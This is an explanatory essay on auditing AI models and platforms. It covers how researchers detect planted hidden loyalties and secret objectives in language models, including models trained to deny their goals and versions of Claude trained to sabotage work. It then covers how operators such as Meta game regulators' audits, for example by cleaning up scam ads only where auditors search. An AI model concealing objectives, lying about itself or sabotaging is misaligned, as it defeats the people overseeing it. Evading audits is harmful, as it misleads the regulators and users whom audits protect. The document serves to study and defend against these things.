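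A good hypothesis about who benefits can reduce the number of conversations an auditor needs. Suppose 1 conversation in 500 is about choosing a kettle, and the model's loyalty to a kettle maker shows in 1 of every 20 of those. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. An auditor who suspects the kettle maker can ask only about choosing kettles, and needs just 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once.

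She may have to test several kinds of product. Testing 100 kinds with 59 conversations each would take 5,900 conversations, still far fewer than the 30,000 needed for random sampling. With more than about 500 kinds, random sampling would take fewer conversations. She can shorten the list by starting with companies that pay the operator or own part of it.

However, an unbiased assistant will also sometimes recommend the $60 kettle, so she has to compare rates, as Lamerton and Roger did with the politicians. If the rates are 18% and 6%, she needs about 110 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

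The number also grows quickly if she has to guess the activating condition. Lamerton and Roger's automated audits used 20 conversations for each combination of beneficiary and condition, so testing 50 possible beneficiaries under 20 possible conditions would require 20,000 conversations, each several turns long. They conclude that a brute-force search is impractical even for a moderately long list.

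### Reading the training data

The examples that taught a model a loyalty may show the condition that activates it, the favoured party and the behaviour together, so an auditor with access to the training data does not have to guess the condition. Lamerton and Roger mixed planted conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another language model rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

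| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

They argue that one correctly flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a sample of 100, but false alarms would be a problem in a large dataset. In the last row, two of about 97 ordinary conversations got the top rating. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

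The planted conversations were also easy to recognise as harmful, since they encouraged acts such as political violence. A conversation in which an assistant recommends one maker's kettle would look harmless. To find a loyalty to a maker, an auditor would do better to count how often the training data favours each one and ask where the examples came from. Even this could fail. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which training passed on a trait through data that looked innocuous.

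### Training a model to admit its aim

Direct questions fail when a model gives false answers about itself, so some researchers retrain the model before questioning it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each one, the model gave a right or wrong answer and then said truthfully whether it had been right. None of the exchanges concerned hidden objectives.

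The researchers then gave the model tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked afterwards whether it had one, the retrained model almost always answered that it did, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the questions caught with the share of "yes" answers that were true, and a perfect score is 1. The original model always answered that it had none and scored 0. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

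However, the secret objective was in the system prompt, so the model could report it by repeating the prompt. An auditor who could read the prompt would not need the method, and the experiment does not show that the method works on an objective encoded in the model's parameters.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested that harder case. They planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of a model and trained one small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. They then attached it to models that were not used to train it. The agent in the *AuditBench* test succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on. The researchers compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for text continuation, which reduces the lead to one percentage point.

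Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a replica of the model from Marks and colleagues' game, which Anthropic describes as able to withstand black-box attacks. With the add-on, the replica's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, up from 2 without it. None of the answers disclosed the objective behind those behaviours, which was to get high scores from the reward model. An auditor would still have had to work out what the behaviours had in common.

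### Comparing models from the inside

White-box methods do not depend on a model's self-reports, but every model has thousands of internal features, and it is hard to tell which are unusual.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a shared catalogue of features from four models, used it to reconstruct the activity of a fifth as closely as possible, and examined what was left over. If all five models represent a concept such as a kettle in much the same way, the catalogue accounts for it, so a habit found only in the fifth model should stand out in the remainder.

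To test this, they planted three objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in each of two models. A feature tied to the planted objective ranked first in all six test runs. On one of the models, they also tried two existing methods, whose best relevant features ranked 12th and 9th. Suppressing the features they found stopped the promotion entirely, and replies on other subjects were also free of it. This is good evidence that those features helped cause the behaviour.

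The test was easier than a real audit, though, because Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing conversations in which the model pursued the planted objective with conversations in which it did not. An auditor who did not already suspect that the objective involved desserts would have had no such conversations to compare. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A bias shared by all the models in the catalogue would have looked normal.

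Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find hidden behaviors without first guessing what they were. They trained a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. One test model quoted Voldemort when users raved about Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts ranked by how much the two models differed, those close to that subject ranked far higher than expected by chance. An auditor could read the top of such a list for clues, provided that the list covers the right subject. The researchers ensured this by adding a few groups close to the planted triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

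Another approach is to measure how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained models on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of the parameters change. Models that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster. This difference distinguished five such models from harmless counterparts, although ten prompting attacks could not tell them apart. An auditor could use the method to test a list of possible beneficiaries without knowing what activates the loyalty, but she would need examples of loyal behaviour towards each one. The researchers have not measured how often the method flags a model that lacks the behaviour or misses one that has it.

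Auditors can also train a probe, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying. Earlier probes failed on models with a hidden goal, but *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports highly effective probes in the same setting. Such a probe would help most once an auditor has a question that would lead the model to lie, because truthful praise for a kettle, for example, contains no lie to detect.

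### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots, with objectives that researchers had planted through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the planted objective easier to detect than one that developed gradually. A real case could also be harder in other respects. Lamerton and Roger's models sometimes failed to act on their loyalty in the automated audits, and a well-funded attacker could probably train a model to act on it more reliably.

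Kane and colleagues tested the method on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6, sometimes produces false claims of having run code. With only 5% of its adjustable parameters free to change, it learned this behaviour 64% as fully as it did with all of them free. Under the same limit, it learned nothing from examples of angry outbursts or of recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had not found in the model. The method can therefore detect some natural tendencies, though making up results is very different from serving a sponsor.

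The test closest to a commercial audit used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions to sabotage Anthropic's work and left two harmless. A researcher who did not know which was which identified all five correctly with two hours and the results of an automated audit. The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The audit had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost in the summary of about 2,100 conversations.

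The audit was a light version of the one Anthropic runs before releasing a model, so its success is relevant to commercial systems. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and some deleted files or stated their goal outright. An assistant that favours one kettle maker would do nothing so obvious, and the auditor would also have to rule out an innocent cause for the preference, such as many good reviews in the training data.

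## Operators that adapt to the audit

Unlike the saboteurs in Anthropic's test, companies can often prepare for an audit, because regulators currently have to notify a platform before they audit it (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*).

Audit manipulation means deliberately making a system look better to an auditor than it is for everyone else. The operator can treat the auditor differently from ordinary users, or change the system around the time of the test. Suppose a platform learns that a regulator will buy job ads to test whether they reach men and women equally. The platform could recognise the regulator's account and deliver only those ads evenly, or it could correct all job ads for the two weeks of the test and then stop. Either way, the regulator would find no skew, and a supermarket's cashier ad would still go mostly to women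 after the test.

If the platform corrects all job ads and leaves the correction on, it has made a real improvement, even if it acted only because it feared a fine. To distinguish this from a change made only for the audit, an auditor has to check whether the change lasts and whether it reaches people and messages outside the test. A system can also change during a study for other reasons, as Facebook's feed did around the 2020 election, and the results may then be unrepresentative even if nobody meant to mislead the researchers.

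### Scam ads in Japan

In December 2025, Reuters described a disputed case based on internal Meta documents. In 2024, Japanese regulators were upset by the many scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff had noticed that the regulators were searching Meta's public ad library as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams.

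Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months, staff found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

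Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called it "disingenuous" to suggest the deletions were misleading. He said Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that deleting a scam ad protects people from it, but the library could still exaggerate the improvement. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches find 100 of them. If Meta deletes those 100, the searches show a 100% fall, but the number of scam ads on the platform falls by only 10%. The regulators could check for this by searching for words they had never used. If those searches still returned as many scam ads as before, most of the improvement would be limited to the usual searches. The fall in user reports is also useful evidence, but it comes from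 Meta and does not show what happened to the ads that the Japanese searches missed.

Meta later used the tactic in other countries, with keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that its systems recheck ads for violations when they appear in a new search. Ads that nobody searches for don't get this extra check. The recheck catches real scams, but it also means that an auditor's search can lead Meta to remove the ads she is trying to count.

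### Scam ads that left Taiwan

Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers, and its digital ministry says the stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96%. But many scammers advertise in several countries at once. Reuters reported that when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the ads more often elsewhere. According to one internal document, revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too.

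Suppose a scammer's budget buys 10,000 views in Taiwan and 20,000 in other countries. If Meta blocks the ad in Taiwan and the whole budget goes to the other countries at the same price, the ad gets 30,000 views there. A regulator who counts views in Taiwan would correctly report a fall from 10,000 to zero, although the total has not changed. The documents show that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, but not that every view moved this way.

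A system that spends an advertiser's budget wherever it can will produce this outcome even if nobody designs it. But Meta's staff knew about it and wrote that scams would keep moving unless the company enforced verification everywhere. Meta considered doing so voluntarily, planned an announcement for 2025 and then cancelled it.

### Lower scores without less harm

Operators can also exploit a safety score if they know how the auditor calculates it. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) describes a platform that replaces harmful posts with equivalent versions that get lower scores.

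Suppose an auditor uses a classifier to score each recommended video for harm from 0 to 1, and requires an average of at most 0.2. Harmless videos score 0, and harmful videos score 0.8 with one caption and 0.1 with another. With the first caption, at most a quarter of the recommendations can be harmful. An operator that switches to the second could recommend only harmful videos and still pass, with an average of 0.1.

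Burnat and Davidson propose giving every version of a video the highest score that any version gets. Changing the caption then has no effect on the score, and the limit of a quarter applies again. The method depends on the auditor correctly deciding which versions are equivalent, and Burnat and Davidson have so far tested it only on synthetic data.

### The auditing game

Researchers study these problems as a game between a platform and an auditor. Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a goal called manipulation-proofness. An audit is manipulation-proof if its result stays approximately true even when the platform later switches models, provided the new model gives the same answer to every query the auditor made.

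*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether well-chosen questions can achieve this. In the paper's game, the platform makes a yes-or-no decision about each person, and the auditor knows which of two groups each person belongs to. The platform answers truthfully during the audit but can afterwards change any decision the auditor did not ask about.

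Suppose a platform decides which of 500 men and 500 women see a job ad. An auditor asks about 50 men and 50 women and learns that 25 of each see it, so she finds no gap. The platform then switches to a model that treats those 100 people the same way but shows the ad to all of the other 450 men and none of the other 450 women. Now 95% of men and 5% of women see it, a gap of 90 percentage points. The platform could instead favour women by just as much, so the gaps consistent with the auditor's answers cover a range of 180 points.

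Godinot and colleagues proved that if the platform's model can fit any pattern of decisions, the range is always

range = 2 − (a₁ + a₀)

where a₁ and a₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor asked about. In the example, it is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8, or 180 points. The formula does not depend on which people she chose or what answers she got, so no strategy can beat a random sample with the same number of people from each group.

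If a model can treat every person separately, an auditor learns nothing about how it treats one person by asking how it treats another. If the auditor knew that the platform used a simple rule, such as showing the ad to everyone under a certain age, they would be able to work out the rule with a few well-chosen questions.

An auditor who worries only about men being favoured can do slightly better. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, proved that the platform can always widen the gap by at least

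(N − B) ÷ s

where N is the number of people whose treatment it would want to change, B is the number of questions and s is the size of the larger group. When half of each group see the ad, N is 500, made up of 250 men who do not see it and 250 women who do. If the auditor could somehow direct all 100 questions at these people, the platform could still create a gap of 80 points. She would need 500 questions, covering half the population, to rule out any increase.

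These are worst cases, and few real models can treat everyone separately. However, Godinot and colleagues showed that an auditor can also do no better than random sampling against models that fit any set of audit answers and still predict well elsewhere, as many large models can. In their experiments with data on students, criminal defendants and incomes, the models that predicted best were usually easy to audit, but a platform could choose a version that was harder to audit, in most cases losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. They conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

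The theorem applies only to a single audit. In the example, a new random sample a month later would consist mostly of people the auditor had not asked about before, so it would reveal the 90-point gap almost immediately.

### False answers during the audit

If a platform can recognise the auditor's questions, it can pass the audit by giving false answers, without changing its model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few false answers it may need. If an audit covers 200 men and 200 women, each answer changes its group's rate by half a percentage point. Two false answers can therefore reduce a gap of 6 points to 5, which is enough to pass if the legal limit is 5 points.

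The auditor can include some questions whose true answers she knows. With 20 of these among the 400, she would have at most a 10% chance of catching one of the two false answers.

The 2026 paper proposes hiding the real test in a larger set of questions. The platform answers them all and commits to its answers so that it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a sample through a cryptographic method that conceals which answers she took. As a result, the platform has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. For a dataset on criminal defendants, Godinot and colleagues calculated that hiding half of a racial gap would take 156 false answers instead of 39. If the auditor already knew 20 of the true answers, her chance of detecting the falsification would rise from 37% to 60%.

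The method helps much less when one group is small. In a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, even 50 known answers gave only a 3% chance of detection. A platform can also pass by falsifying enough of the larger set.

### Private and public test data

An auditor with her own data can check whether a platform's answers are plausible as well as fair. Suppose a job site has to notify equal shares of men and women about a vacancy. The auditor has privately checked 500 men and 500 women, and found that 300 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified. The site's real system notifies 300 men and 200 women, and 100 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong.

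To appear fair, the site changes 100 answers so that it seems to notify 250 people from each group. If 80 of those answers were right and 20 were wrong, changing them raises its errors from 100 to 160. An auditor who knows that good systems have error rates of at most 12% on this task would suspect that the answers did not come from the site's real system.

If the site knew her data, it could pass both tests. It could give the correct answer for 900 people and false answers for 50 qualified men and 50 unqualified women. It would then appear to notify 250 people from each group with an error rate of only 10%, while its ordinary users got the same decisions as before. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that if some answers would look both fair and plausible to the auditor, a platform that knows what she considers plausible can always give them. A public dataset is therefore a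 poor defence against manipulation.

Private data does not always help either. If equal shares of men and women were qualified, making the answers more equal could also make them more accurate, giving the auditor no reason for suspicion. In the researchers' experiments, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. As the auditor used more cases, the gap they could hide shrank to zero when the task was to recognise whether someone in a photo was smiling, but they could still hide part of the gap at 5,000 cases when the task was to predict whether someone had a job. The method works best when the right answer is clear, and nobody can say which posts are right for Dana's feed.

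### Comparing official data with what users see

For a feed, auditors can use a record of what people actually saw as the reference. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that gives regulators a special interface for audits. The paper proves that an auditor who relies on this interface alone cannot detect false answers that satisfy the rule she is checking, however many questions she asks. She needs a second source, such as pages scraped from the public site.

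Researchers who made such comparisons during the 2024 European Parliament elections found that data from TikTok's official interface did not match data from its public one. But a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a technical fault or a delay in updating one source.

The auditor therefore has to know how many mismatches an honest platform would produce. Suppose 5% of posts normally differ between the two sources. In a check of 100 posts, an honest platform would produce 10 or more mismatches less than 3% of the time, so 20 would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But if the platform had persuaded the auditor that 20% of posts normally differ, 20 mismatches would look normal to her. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the comparison fails if the auditor relies on the platform for the normal mismatch rate.

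The second source can contain some errors. In a simulation with income data, the researchers guessed people's gender from their first names with 94.2% accuracy. They detected manipulation 70% of the time by cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, and every time by cross-checking about 340. The method works only if the platform cannot recognise the auditor on its public site.

### Updates after the audit

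Operators often have good reasons to change a model after an audit. Instagram can retrain its Explore models every hour, and a rule that froze the audited version would also stop the company from fixing mistakes.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose that the operator tell the auditor what kind of model it wants to use next. The auditor takes a random sample of the old model's decisions and looks for models of that kind that would leave the gap between the groups unchanged. The operator can then switch to any model the auditor approves.

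The number of decisions the auditor needs depends on how many different ways the new kind of model could treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with their SP (statistical parity) dimension, where parity means equal rates for both groups. They show that it is never larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how much data it takes to learn a model of that kind. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

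In tests of the approach, a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) replaced a simple model. With 1,000 decisions, the estimates of the gap were off by about 2.3 percentage points for data on criminal defendants and 0.8 points for data on students.

The approach works only if the operator announces its updates honestly. It also protects only the property the auditor measured, so a job site could keep the same gap between men and women while starting to favour a sponsor's vacancies.

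### Defences and their costs

Unannounced tests prevent an operator from preparing, but the auditor has to pay for ads, maintain realistic accounts, and do without the internal data that a cooperating operator could provide. Platforms can object on security grounds, because test accounts look much like the fake accounts that platforms are supposed to remove. If auditors' accounts were exempt from removal, the platform would know which accounts to treat well. As a compromise, the regulator could register the accounts with an independent body that identifies them only after the test.

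Using several independent sources makes it harder for an operator to clean up everything an auditor sees. Besides requiring verification, Taiwan built a website where people can report scams and an AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform. Additional sources cost money, and two sources are not independent if both come from the platform's own database. Recordings of real feeds also raise a privacy problem, because they contain posts by people who never agreed to take part. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping only the details they need for the comparison.

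Repeated measurement, even if it isn't constant, makes it risky to behave well only during an audit. If a platform breaks a rule in 26 weeks of the year and the auditor tests in five weeks chosen at random, the chance that all five fall in weeks when the platform complies is only 2.5%. But more tests produce more false alarms, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold and therefore larger samples.

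Operators may also object that repeated questions could reveal a model they consider a trade secret. This concern is reasonable but does not justify refusing all audits. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 method reveals no more answers to the auditor than an ordinary test of the same size. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes how operators can prove, without disclosing the model, that the answers they gave to real users met a fairness limit. Both methods use cryptographic commitments to stop the operator from changing its records later.

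Penalties for inconsistency can deter operators from cheating even if auditors don't catch every case. Suppose cheating saves a company $10 million. If the chance of detection is 37%, the fine has to exceed $27 million to make cheating unprofitable on average, but at 60% a fine of $17 million is enough. A mismatch may also come from a software error or from an experiment that shows different versions to different users, so a regulator should ask for an explanation and check it before imposing a fine. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) also recommend treating unfairness and manipulation as separate findings, since they call for different legal responses.

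The size of the fine also affects whether an operator complies. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta complied after staff calculated that the total would exceed its profits there. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced that Meta appeared to have broken the Digital Services Act by failing to protect users from scam ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the preliminary finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

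If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Smalley (2026) reported in *European Commission*. On Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that would be about $9.9 billion. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, for a total of up to about $9.9 billion. Even the maximum fine would therefore only about equal Meta's highest estimate of the cost of verification, and the expected fine would be lower if Meta thought it might avoid paying.
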